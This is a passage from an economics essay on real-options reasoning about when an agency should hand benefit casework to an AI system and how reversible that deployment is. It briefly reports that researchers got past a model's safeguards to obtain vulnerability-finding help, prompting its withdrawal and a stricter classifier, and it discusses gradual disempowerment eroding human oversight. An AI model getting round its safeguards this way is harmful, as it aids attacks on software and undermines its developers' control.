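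This factor depends on its inputs, so it is not a general safety margin for irreversible decisions. With the other figures unchanged, it falls to about 1.4 at a volatility of 10 percent and rises to about 2.8 at 30 percent. Doubling the payout rate to 8 percent also lowers it to about 1.4, because waiting becomes more expensive. McDonald and Siegel consider the chance that the benefits suddenly drop to zero, for example because a rival introduces a better product. This chance has the same effect as a higher discount rate, and at 4 percent a year it would reduce the factor from 2 to about 1.6.

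For a public project, McDonald and Siegel treat W as the analysts' best guess of the social benefit. Volatility then measures how much that guess is likely to change as news comes in, not how uncertain it is today. An agency may be very unsure whether an AI system will work, but its estimate will hardly change if nobody is investigating. If the interest and payout rates are also equal, the factor is close to 1 and the ordinary rule applies.

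### The double-counting error

Freeman and his critics agreed that a cost-benefit study should not list QOV as a separate benefit and add it to the others. Fisher and Hanemann contrasted QOV with existence value, which is what people would pay for a wilderness to survive even if they never use it. Existence value is a separate benefit from use, so an analyst should add the two. Likewise, if claimants prefer to deal with a person, that is a further benefit of keeping the caseworkers. QOV instead comes from choosing better among benefits that the analyst has already listed.

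Adding quasi-option value (QOV) to an analysis that already accounts for it can lead to the wrong decision. With a first-year saving of 40, handing over now is worth 55 and waiting is worth 45. If an analyst adds the QOV of 30 to the 45, waiting appears to be worth 75, and the analyst recommends keeping the caseworkers, which leaves the agency 10 worse off. The double count raises the break-even saving from the correct 30 to 60, so at any saving between those figures the agency waits when it should hand over.

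An analysis that ignores learning needs to be corrected once. But to find the 30, the analyst must work out what the agency would do after each possible finding, and that calculation directly gives the correct value of waiting.

A simpler way to avoid the error is to compare complete plans. McDonald and Siegel describe investing today and investing tomorrow as mutually exclusive projects, and the usual rule for such projects is to choose the one with the highest NPV. The agency can list "hand over now" at 25, "wait for the findings, then decide" at 45, and "keep the caseworkers permanently" at 0. The second plan has the highest NPV, and QOV does not need to be added separately.

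## When the prospect of learning does and does not favour caution

The 1974 result covers all-or-nothing choices and choices whose benefits are proportional to their scale. If benefits are proportional and the agency permanently hands over half its cases, learning can improve only its later decision about the other half. Full learning is therefore worth 30 to an agency that has handed over nothing, 15 to one that has handed over half, and nothing to one that has handed over everything.

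Learning favours caution because of this fall in the value of information. For any first step, the payoff with learning is the payoff without it plus the value of information to someone who has already taken that step. The prospect of learning therefore favours a smaller step if that value falls as the step gets larger, and a larger step if it rises. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) also treats the value of information as a function of the first decision.

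The value need not fall when the agency can choose any scale and harm grows faster than use. For example, an appeals office might cope with a few wrongful refusals but not with thousands.

### Choosing a share of cases

Suppose the agency gives the AI system a share x₁ of its cases in the first year and a share x₂ in later years. It saves 80x₁ − 70x₁² in the first year and 120x₂ − 60x₂² in the later years. Savings grow more slowly than use because the agency hands over the easiest cases first. The system still has a 25 percent chance of being flawed, and a flawed system also does harm of 180x₂² in the later years. As before, a full handover yields 10 in the first year, then a gain of 60 if the system is sound or a loss of 120 if it is flawed.

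The first choice can affect the later one in two ways. One is a hard constraint, in which the agency cannot replace the caseworkers it dismisses, so x₂ cannot be less than x₁. The other is accumulating harm, in which wrongful refusals from both periods join the same appeals backlog. A flawed system then does harm of 45(x₁ + x₂)², which is again 180 if the agency hands over everything in both periods.

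| Harm from a flawed system depends on | Can the agency cut the share later? | Best first-year share, no learning | Best first-year share, full learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later use only | Yes | 57% | 57% |
| Later use only | No | 57% | 42% |
| Use in both periods | Yes | 38% | 44% |
| Use in both periods | No | 38% | 42% |

With neither link, the prospect of learning makes no difference to the first-year share. With the hard constraint alone, it lowers the share, which is the familiar result. Accumulating harm alone also makes the agency start lower, but the prospect of learning then justifies starting somewhat higher than without it, because the agency can make up for heavy early use by cutting back if the news is bad.

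With both links, whether learning raises or lowers the first-year share depends on the numbers. Here it raises the share from 38 to 42 percent. If the first year instead saved 80x₁ − 40x₁², which is 40 for a full handover, learning would lower the share from 62 to 55 percent.

### Epstein's condition

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gave a general test for the direction. Let p be the decision-maker's estimate of the chance of failure after the news arrives, and let J(x₁, p) be the best expected payoff from the later years, given the first choice and that estimate. The test uses the slope ∂J/∂x₁, the effect of a slightly larger first step on the later payoff:

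- if ∂J/∂x₁ is concave in p, better information lowers the best x₁, or leaves it unchanged
- if ∂J/∂x₁ is convex in p, better information raises the best x₁, or leaves it unchanged

With more than two possible outcomes, p becomes a list of probabilities, but the test is the same.

This follows from Jensen's inequality again. News moves p up or down around today's estimate, and the prospect of that movement makes a larger first step more attractive if the slope is convex in p and less attractive if it is concave.

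For the agency with accumulating harm and no hard constraint, raising the first-year share from 38 to 39 percent adds about 0.26 million to expected later harm without learning. With learning, the same increase adds nothing if the system works and about 0.71 million if it is flawed, which averages only 0.18 million. The slope is convex, so learning favours a higher share.

A hard constraint has the opposite effect when harm depends only on later use. The agency loses nothing later from a larger first step if it would want to keep at least that share, but the loss grows as p rises above the point where it would want to cut back. This makes the slope concave. Epstein found the same pattern for a planner who can pave any amount of farmland but can never restore it. Better information leads the planner to pave less in the first period. The information matters only if it separates cases in which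 the planner would want farmland back from those in which the planner would not. A report that only distinguishes between two kinds of disaster, after which the planner would regret the paving equally, has no effect on the first choice.

When the slope is neither concave nor convex, Epstein's theorem establishes only that some improvements in information would raise the first choice and others would lower it, so the analyst has to specify the inquiry. The test is also awkward to apply, because J already includes the best later response. In *Option Value and Flexibility*, Salanié and Treich (2009) give corresponding conditions that apply directly to the payoffs, and they conclude that ambiguity is the rule.

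### The single-peak condition

Freixas and Laffont (1984), in *On the Irreversibility Effect*, studied a narrower problem, in which the first choice affects later benefits only by limiting later choices. Let x₁ now be the amount of land a planner preserves, which caps the amount available later. They found that learning never reduces preservation if the present benefit plus the best expected later benefit, B₁(x₁) + J(x₁, p), is strictly quasi-concave. This means that the total has a single peak and no flat stretches.

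Their counterexample has two equally likely states. The later benefit of preserved land is 2x₂ in the first and 1 − cos x₂, which rises and falls in waves, in the second. The present benefit is constant up to about 7.9 units of preserved land and then falls by 1.25 per unit. A planner who expects no news preserves about 8.9 units, but one who expects full news preserves only 7.9. If the second state occurs, the informed planner can reduce the preserved land to about 3.1 units, where the later benefit reaches an earlier peak, and so has less use for the extra land.

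Benefits that rise and fall like this are unusual. They are conceivable for an AI rollout, for example if a half-automated office works worse than either a fully human or a fully automated one. But the agency would need evidence of that before relying on the counterexample.

### Risk aversion and prudence

So far the agency has been risk-neutral. To drop that assumption, let v(c) be the satisfaction, or utility, that someone gets from consuming an amount c. Its first derivative v′ is the value of a little more consumption. For a risk-averse person v′ falls as c rises, so a dollar matters more to them when they are poor. Absolute risk aversion measures how quickly it falls:

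A = −v″/v′

Prudence concerns saving. Suppose v′ = 1/c, and someone expects to have 100 next year. An extra dollar then is worth 1/100, or 0.0100. If they instead face an even chance of 50 or 150, the extra dollar is worth 0.0133 on average, a third more, so they have a reason to save for it. Miles Kimball introduced a measure of this motive in 1990, called absolute prudence:

P = −v‴/v″

According to Courbage, Rey and Treich in *Prevention and precaution*, a prudent person wants more wealth in the period when they bear the risk. Risk aversion alone does not imply this. If marginal utility, v′, falls linearly with wealth, the person dislikes risk, but adding a risk to next year's income does not change the average value of an extra dollar, so they save no more than before.

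### Why expecting to learn can justify more risk

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, used these measures to test the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration's version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They asked whether the prospect of better science should make people start prevention earlier.

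In their model, people consume c₁ now and c₂ later of a good that may turn out to be toxic. They choose c₁ to maximize

u(c₁) + E[ max E[ v(c₂ − z(δc₁ + c₂)) ] ]

where u is utility in the first period, z is the unknown damage per unit, and δ is the fraction of early consumption that remains toxic. The outer average is over the possible news. The max is over c₂, which people choose after hearing it, and the inner average is over the damage that is still uncertain.

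Better information has two opposing effects on c₁. People who will know more can choose c₂ better, so they expect to be better off later and have less reason to hold back now. Gollier and colleagues call this a wealth effect, and its strength depends on A. But people who will act on the news will also take more exposure after good news and less after bad, so their later consumption is harder to predict today. Prudent people respond by cutting early use, and the strength of this precautionary effect depends on P. For small risks, or when the damage has only two possible values, learning brings earlier prevention if and only if

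P ≥ 2A

at every level of consumption. If P is less than 2A throughout, learning leads to more use today.

A common assumption is constant relative risk aversion, which means that people's attitude to a gamble over a given percentage of their wealth does not depend on how rich they are. The utility function is v(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), where γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. Differentiating gives

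v′ = c^(−γ), v″ = −γc^(−γ−1), v‴ = γ(γ + 1)c^(−γ−2)

so A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c. The condition for learning to reduce early use is γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. At γ = 1, where utility is logarithmic, the two effects cancel.

This condition is hard to meet. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, and note that a value of around 30 would be needed to explain the high historical returns on shares. If γ is above 1, very risk-averse people should consume more of the suspect good when they expect to learn about it, the opposite of what the precautionary principle suggests.

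Adding the constraint that people cannot remove toxic material faster than it decays favours caution. In simulations with γ = 0.5, optimal early consumption falls from 10 to 4 as the news becomes more reliable without the constraint, and to below 2 with it. At γ = 1, learning reduces early consumption only when the constraint binds. At γ = 2, the effects conflict, and with the constraint in place, more reliable news lowers early consumption over one range and raises it over another.

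The same comparison can matter even under risk neutrality. Let G(x₂) be the later gains from use and D(x₁ + x₂) the damage, which an unknown factor multiplies. Salanié and Treich show that without a hard constraint, learning raises early use if this sum is positive:

[2(−G″/G′) − G‴/(−G″)] + [2D″/D′ − D‴/D″]

The first bracket is twice the "risk aversion" of the gains function, minus its "prudence". Here both terms describe only how quickly the gains from extra use diminish. The agency's gains and harms are quadratic, so their third derivatives are zero and the sum is positive. Functions with other shapes can make the sum zero or negative.

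### Are the exceptions special cases?

In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) defended the original result, arguing that the conditions of Freixas and Laffont and of Gollier and colleagues are sufficient but not necessary, so learning can still favour caution when those conditions fail. They reported that a small change to the wavy benefit function restores the effect, even though the total still lacks a single peak.

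Narain and colleagues also proposed a broader definition of the irreversibility effect, in which the prospect of learning moves the first choice towards whatever leaves the most flexibility. One of Epstein's examples is a firm that buys machinery before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. The prospect of learning the price may lead the firm to buy more machinery or less. Narain and colleagues count both as the irreversibility effect, because the amount of machinery that allows the widest range of output depends on how easily workers can replace machines.

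They accepted two real exceptions, the wavy benefit function and Epstein's example of a saver who will learn next year what return their savings can earn, but considered both unusual. If the saver strongly prefers steady consumption, the prospect of learning makes them save less now, although saving keeps more options open. In simulations that separated this preference from risk aversion, the exception appeared only when people were unwilling to shift consumption between years, however risk-averse they were. *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking*, the 2007 version, keeps this exception. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, an earlier version, adds that the effect holds if the value of information increases with flexibility.

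They are right that a failed sufficient condition proves nothing by itself, but there are still cases in which learning demonstrably favours more use. With two possible levels of damage and no hard constraint, Gollier and colleagues' condition determines whether learning favours more use or less. The two exceptions also do not cover the agency in the last row of the table. Its payoffs are sums of money with a single peak, and it cannot reverse its first step, yet learning raises its first-year share. The agency needs to know how many cases to hand over, and the broader definition of flexibility does not help it decide.

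Much of the disagreement comes from treating two problems as one. The 1974 argument is about hard constraints on later choice, and it holds where earlier use has no other effect on later payoffs. The conditions on prudence and the agency's third row are about harm that accumulates. With such harm, the prospect of learning can favour more early use even if every later option stays open.

### A partial rollout

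For an AI system, the simple result holds if the agency faces an all-or-nothing choice, or if gains and losses are proportional to the number of cases. If the agency instead chooses what share of cases the system handles, and gains and harms are not proportional to that share, the result still holds if the agency cannot reduce the share later and a flawed system's later harm depends only on the cases it is handling at that time. Wrongful refusals that officials correct one by one, at a steady cost, might fit this description.

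The agency has to calculate whether the prospect of learning favours caution if early errors make later ones more damaging, as happens when appeals pile up or when the system's past decisions become the records used for new ones. It should also do so if claimants bear the losses and are risk-averse, because the comparison between P and 2A may then matter.

The effect of learning also needs to be computed when reversal is possible but costly. Salanié and Treich found that the irreversibility effect is not robust when a gradual adjustment cost replaces the hard constraint. If the agency whose harm depends only on later use pays 60(x₂ − x₁)² only when it cuts the share, learning lowers the best starting share from 57 to 52 percent. If it also pays to expand, learning raises the best starting share to 63 percent, because starting low would make it expensive to expand after good news.

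Doubts about future restraint can justify an early limit on use, independently of these calculations. Guillouet and Martimort (2020), in *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency*, study activities that could pass a tipping point. They find that an initial restriction is worthwhile when passing the tipping point early is unlikely, because decision-makers would otherwise increase the activity too quickly. An agency with such doubts about itself could therefore have good reason to cap the first-year share, even where the prospect of learning alone would favour a higher share.

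## How far an AI deployment can be undone

In the agency's case so far, handing over has been permanent, but few AI deployments are. An organization can usually switch a system off, hire people again and compensate those it has harmed, if it is willing to pay. The reversal cost, R, is everything lost or spent in returning to the earlier arrangement after a deployment has gone wrong.

If the system is flawed and the agency goes back, it loses R instead of 120. The handover is fully reversible when R is 0 and effectively irreversible when R is 120, because the agency then loses as much by going back as by keeping the flawed system.

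R, the cost of reversing the deployment, has three parts: restoring the earlier software, restoring the earlier organization (its staff, skills, records and suppliers) and repairing the harm to claimants. Suppose these cost 2, 26 and 12, so R is 40. An official who promises that the agency can switch the system off at any time is referring only to the software, which accounts for 2 of the 40.

The 12 is the cost of wrongful refusals that happened before anyone noticed the fault. The agency can no longer prevent them, so they should not affect its decision whether to go back. Without the 12, carrying on would cost 108 and going back would cost 28. The difference is still 80, as it is between 120 and 40.

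### Restoring the software

Returning to an earlier version of a program is easy if someone has kept that version working. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models AI developers as choosing between two kinds of update: a "patch", which is cheap and easy to reverse, and a "pivot", such as a new base model, which is expensive and harder to reverse. This theory of release timing is not yet backed by data, but the distinction is also useful to customers. If an agency has adjusted its forms and checks to one AI model, a pivot by the supplier may leave it with no earlier version to return to.

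The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 was a large test of whether an AI deployment can be undone. On June 9, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a government order on June 12 barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user from both models. Its other models stayed available.

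Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted its controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order, with a stricter classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also stops more harmless coding requests than before. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 returned only for select US organizations with government approval.

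A developer that runs a model on servers it controls can therefore withdraw it from a very large number of people almost at once. But this case was easy because the models had been out for only three days, so few customers could have reorganized their work around them, and older models could take over many of the same tasks. A withdrawal after three years would leave many more offices with no other way of doing the work.

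A developer can't withdraw a model in this way once it has published the model's weights. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The order applied to the company's own service but could not affect the weights of its R1 model, which DeepSeek had published that month under a licence that lets anyone copy and modify them. The software part of R is then effectively unlimited for the developer.

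Publishing a model's weights makes the developer's decision harder to reverse but the customer's easier to reverse. An agency that runs a downloaded model keeps its copy whatever the developer does, so it can always return to last year's version, while an agency that rents access over the internet can lose a model overnight, as Anthropic's customers did.

Suppliers matter in another way. Gaurav Tewari, a venture investor, argues that a deployment builds the current model, vendor and data systems into an organization's daily work. In Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, the parameter ρ is the share of later progress that an installed system can use without a new round of major spending. If the best available AI improves from m₀ to M, the installed system performs at

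m₀ + ρ(M − m₀)

If the best systems improve from 100 to 150, an agency with a ρ of 0.2 reaches 110 and one with a ρ of 0.8 reaches 140. Tewari calls ρ modularity. It describes how easily an agency can move to a better system, not how easily it can return to caseworkers. Some precautions help with both, such as keeping data in a format that other systems can read. But an agency could replace one AI supplier with another in a week and still have nobody left who can decide a claim by hand.

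### Restoring the organization

Skills are harder to store than software. Some of the first clinical evidence that AI use may erode them comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. The same doctors then worked with the system on some days and without it on others, depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the system was introduced with 648 from the three months after.

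The share of unaided examinations in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points while it was on, so the unaided loss was about three quarters of that gain. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

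The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something other than AI use may have changed between them. Patients in the later period were slightly younger and included more men, though the result held after adjustment for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and other trends over time as possible explanations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

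A Norwegian trial addressed the agency's question more directly because it measured doctors' performance after the AI was removed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after AI use. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

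| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's result after removal differed significantly from its starting point. Six doctors did worse than before, five did better and two stayed about the same.

The two results are compatible. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, this part of R is a few months of poorer work rather than full retraining. But their trial could have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from 24 percent lower odds of finding a polyp to 12 percent higher, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25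 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Both studies also followed people who kept doing the job, and none of them spent a year away from it. The studies therefore don't show what happens when an agency dismisses its caseworkers and later has to rehire them or train new ones. They are closer to a partial handover in which every caseworker still decides some claims, and the Norwegian result is moderately encouraging for that arrangement.

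Some companies that gave customer service work to AI have since turned back to people. Klarna, a Swedish payments firm, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and the firm began recruiting people again while keeping the assistant. In Australia, Commonwealth Bank cut 45 customer service jobs in July 2025 after introducing an AI voice system. The staff's union said calls were increasing and took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologized and offered the employees their jobs back.

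The bank reversed its decision within weeks, while the staff it needed were still there. Two years later, it would have had to recruit new staff. Klarna's reversal was only partial, and call centre work takes less time to learn than the rules of a benefits system. Both cases show that going back is possible, but it would probably cost the agency more.

Good records would reduce that cost but not remove it. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) uses the Greek word *metis* for practical knowledge that people acquire through experience, and divides it into two kinds. Operational metis is familiarity with a particular system, which a newcomer can acquire with enough time. Constitutive metis exists only in dealing with a particular person or situation, and writing it down destroys it. Li's example is an oncologist who learns, in conversation with a patient and a divided family, what the patient means by quality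 of life.

Li argues from social theory, without testing the claim, that no improvement in AI will remove the need for constitutive metis. The agency needs only the much weaker claim that a caseworker knows some things that are not in the file, such as which employers send misleading pay records. The agency loses that knowledge when the caseworker leaves, even if it keeps every document.

### Repairing harm to people

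Li also points out that an action on a computer can have irreversible legal, financial and institutional consequences. Deleting a wrongful refusal from the database takes seconds, but by then the claimant may have missed the rent and lost their home, and a back payment does not restore the tenancy.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system for recovering supposed overpayments of benefits, shows how long such costs can last. It used a simple calculation from averaged income, not machine learning. The government abandoned the scheme in 2020 and refunded or cancelled the unlawful debts. In September 2025, long after switching off the calculation had stopped new debts, it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation for the old ones.

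Harm of this kind grows with every month that a fault goes unnoticed. Only faster detection or a smaller rollout can limit it, because an undo capability cannot reduce harm that has already happened. Claimants bear part of R, so the agency will underestimate R if it counts only its own spending and leaves out losses that claimants never recover.

### The price of an undo capability

Suppose for now that trouble always comes to light by the end of the first year and that the agency always acts on it. Handing over now is then worth

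10 + (0.75 × 60) − 0.25R = 55 − 0.25R

With R at 120, this is the original 25. Cutting R to 40 raises it to 45, a gain of 0.25 × 80 = 20. An agency that will deploy now in any case should be willing to pay up to 20 for that reduction.

Waiting a year with full learning is also worth 45, so the agency is indifferent between the two courses when R is 40. An agency that would otherwise have waited therefore benefits only from reductions in R below 40, and even a free and perfect reversal is worth just 10 to it, the first-year saving it would have lost by waiting. A supplier who advertises an undo capability as worth 20 assumes that the customer would have deployed without one.

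An undo capability also costs money when nobody needs it. The agency might keep some caseworkers in practice, maintain the old records system and pay for an exit clause in its contract. If k is the cost of all this up front, handing over now is worth 55 − k − 0.25R. It beats waiting if

k + 0.25R < 10

The left-hand side is the full expected price of being able to go back, and the right-hand side is the first-year saving.

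| Preparation | k | R | k + 0.25R | Hand over now is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 120 | 30 | 25 |
| A small team keeps deciding claims | 3 | 24 | 9 | 46 |
| Half the caseworkers stay | 8 | 12 | 11 | 44 |

With these illustrative figures, the small team makes starting now worthwhile by a margin of 1. Keeping half the caseworkers makes a reversal cheaper still, but it costs more than it saves, so the agency would do better to wait. If the chance of failure were 10 percent instead of 25, the condition would be k + 0.1R < 10, and the agency could accept any reversal cost below 100 with no preparation.

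The agency will rarely know R in advance. Mäler finds that when a planner is unsure whether a change will prove reversible, the best amount of development lies between the best amounts for a reversible and an irreversible change. For a risk-neutral agency with an all-or-nothing choice, only the average matters. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that going back will cost 30, and a 25 percent chance that the agency can't go back at all and loses 120. The average is 22.5 + 30 = 52.5, which is above the threshold of 40, so the agency should wait, even though the most likely outcome favours starting.

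If the agency chooses what share of cases to hand over, the reversal cost also affects how the prospect of learning changes its first step. Suppose harm depends only on later use, as in the earlier version, and the agency pays 40 to take back all its cases and proportionally less to take back fewer. Full learning then lowers the best first-year share from 57 to 50 percent. But if the first-year saving rises to 140x₁ − 70x₁², or 70 for a full handover, learning raises the best share from 74 to 93 percent. An agency that expects to learn whether the system is flawed can start with a large share and pay to cut back only if it is.

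Mäler agrees that a constant cost per unit has no uniform effect, but he concludes that learning raises small first steps and lowers large ones, the opposite of what happens in this example. The difference seems to arise because he applies Epstein's test to how the slope changes with the first step, x₁, when the test concerns how the slope changes with the probability p.

The agency goes back at most once, but an organization that can switch repeatedly should pay attention to even small reversal costs. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* (Davis and Cairns, 2015) models a firm that can open and close a plant as often as it likes and recovers a fixed share of its investment each time it closes. In the paper's numerical example, a firm that recovers everything opens when the price of its product rises above 1 cent and closes when the price falls below 1 cent. If it loses just 2 percent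 of its investment at each closure, it waits to open until the price reaches 1.2 cents and stays open until the price falls to 0.8 cents.

Davis and Cairns cite estimates that the recoverable share is 87 percent in US manufacturing and 28 percent in aerospace, a more specialized sector. A caseworker's knowledge of one country's benefit rules is also specialized. Davis and Cairns's example also shows that a firm with something to lose by closing will keep operating at prices too low for it to have opened. The agency might likewise be right to keep a mediocre system that it would not choose today.

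### Whether anyone would use it

So far the agency has always noticed a flawed system and always gone back. Let s be, as before, the probability of detecting trouble if the system is flawed. Let e be the probability that someone then has both the authority and the will to reverse the handover. The undo capability saves 120 − R only if the system is flawed, the agency finds out and somebody acts, so it is worth

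0.25 · s · e · (120 − R)

With an R of 40 and an s of 0.8, this comes to 16e.

| e | Value of the undo | Expected later loss, including reversal | Hand over now is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 14 | 41 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 18 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 22 | 33 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 26 | 29 |
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 25 |

A low e reduces the value of being able to undo the deployment, but it does not make the system less likely to fail or a flawed system less harmful if left running. The expected harm from leaving the system running is 0.25 × 120 = 30 in every row, but the agency avoids less of it when e is low. An agency that knows it would never go back should set R at 120 in its calculations, however little going back would cost.

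If the agency is sure to heed a warning that arrives before the handover, waiting for an inquiry that detects trouble equally well is worth 15 + (30 × 0.8) = 39. Handing over now is then better only if e is above 0.875. But an agency that ignores warnings after a handover may also ignore them beforehand. If the same e applied in both cases, waiting would be worth 15 + 24e and handing over 25 + 16e, so handing over would be better at every value of e. A low e therefore favors waiting only if organizations find it harder to stop a system than to refuse one.

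An organization trying out something new often lacks the clear price and fixed expiry date that the holder of a share option has. When a system disappoints, the supplier may offer a new version, or a manager may propose using it for simpler cases, and each suggestion is a reason to continue a little longer. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that the more a firm's own exploration changes the choices open to it, the less structured its decision to abandon a project becomes. They conclude that a series of staged investments is not an option merely because the firm could stop after any stage.

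Their article drew several replies. One, *Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?* (2004), argues that organizations are likely to keep funding failing projects mainly when they are regulated or don't seek profit. This is reassuring for business strategy but not for a benefits agency, which has no competitors and may have a minister's reputation tied to the system. The reply also argues that when returns are volatile, making the best use of an option requires flexible timing, which is a reason not to fix a date for the decision.

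Adner and Levinthal responded in *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004) that their critics had treated abandonment as a simple problem of implementation. In their view, an organization that gets good at stopping projects will also stop some that would have led to useful discoveries.

The agency example gives a figure for that trade-off. Suppose a binding rule, such as automatic reversal when the error rate passes a set level, raises e from 0.5 to 0.9. With R at 40 and s at 0.8, this adds 16 × 0.4 = 6.4 to the value of the undo. But the rule may also shut down a sound system after a bad month. The agency would then lose the later gain of 60 and spend 28 to restore the software and the organization, a total loss of 88. Since the system is sound with a probability of 0.75, the rule is worthwhile only if it would wrongly end fewer than about 10 percent of sound systems. The loss from such a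 mistake would be much smaller if the rule only suspended the system temporarily. Under the government's order to Anthropic, which the company considered a misunderstanding, customers lost 19 days of access but not the model itself.

An agency may have good reason to keep a system even if the whole project was a mistake. Once it has paid for the system, the remaining costs of continuing may be lower than the cost of going back. Adner (2007), in *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, describes this as "rational escalation in the presence of sunk costs". The obstacle in this case is a high R rather than a low e, and the remedies differ. Maintaining caseworkers' skills lowers R, while giving a named official the power and budget to stop the system raises e.

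An AI deployment can become harder to undo over time. *Real Options Meet Organizational Theory* (2007) argues that when an organization integrates a new venture from the start, its routines and culture become increasingly entangled with the venture, and abandoning it becomes more expensive. An agency could slow this by running the AI system as a separate unit for the first year, but it would lose some of the savings from integrating the system with its other operations.

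In the known cases of reversal, someone outside the organization often forced the decision. A union challenged Commonwealth Bank's job cuts, and the US government ordered the restrictions that led Anthropic to withdraw its models. These cases cannot be used to estimate e, because organizations that quietly keep a bad system don't make the news. But they suggest that e depends partly on whether people with an interest in stopping the system are still able to.

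### When deployment lowers e

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that widespread deployment could take those means away. They start from the premise that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Employers need workers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so people can press their demands by withholding work or cooperation as well as by voting. If AI does more of this work, institutions depend less on people and have weaker reasons to respond to them. This can happen without any AI system seizing power, through replacements that each make sense for the organization making them.

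The paper also argues that losses of influence in one area can spread to others. For example, companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying for favourable rules, and a government that relies on AI for its revenue and administration has less reason to resist. By the time people want to reverse course, they may have lost the bargaining power to do so. In the terms of the agency example, each deployment lowers e for itself and for other deployments.

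The mechanism operates on a small scale at the agency. The handover removes the caseworkers, who are the most likely to notice wrongful refusals and object to them. The finance ministry cuts the budget by the 10 saved each year, so going back requires new money. Other departments start to use the system's decisions in their own work and come to oppose a shutdown. After some years, the officials who review the system may depend on another AI system to measure how well the first one performs.

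The argument is less certain for whole societies. Kulveit and colleagues reason from how institutions work and from historical comparisons, without measurements of e. Citizens keep the vote even if they lose their jobs, and AI tools could help claimants and journalists find errors that caseworkers would have missed. Governments can still act quickly, as the order of June 2026 showed. But hardly anyone depended on those models yet, so the order is weak evidence of how a government would treat a system that had been running its benefit payments for ten years.

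An agency that accepts even part of the argument should not use the same e for every year. Suppose that e is 0.9 and R is 40 in the first year, and that by the fifth year e has fallen to 0.3 and R has risen to 80, although the contract, the exit clause and the written plan for going back have not changed. With s at 0.8, the undo is worth 14.4 if the trouble comes to light in the first year, but only 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 40 = 2.4 if it comes to light in the fifth.

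## Whether knowledge comes from waiting or from use

So far the learning has been independent, because the auditors will report whether or not the agency hands over its cases. But some faults may appear only when a system decides real claims. Learning is then dependent, because the agency can get the information only by taking at least part of the irreversible step.

If the agency can learn nothing without using the system, QOV is zero and the agency should hand over now, as in the earlier case without learning, where acting was worth 25 and waiting 15. This is the strongest objection to waiting because it is consistent with everything in the 1974 argument except the assumption that new information will arrive while the agency waits.

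### The exchange of 1984 and 1985

Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, and Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, raised this objection to Arrow and Fisher. If people can discover the effects of using up a natural resource only by using some of it, a planner should develop at least a small part now. Freeman made the extreme assumption that any development, however little, reveals everything and that leaving the land alone reveals nothing.

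Fisher and Hanemann accepted the logic in their 1985 reply. They thought its practical importance in a given case depended on whether the information really comes only from development and how much development it takes.

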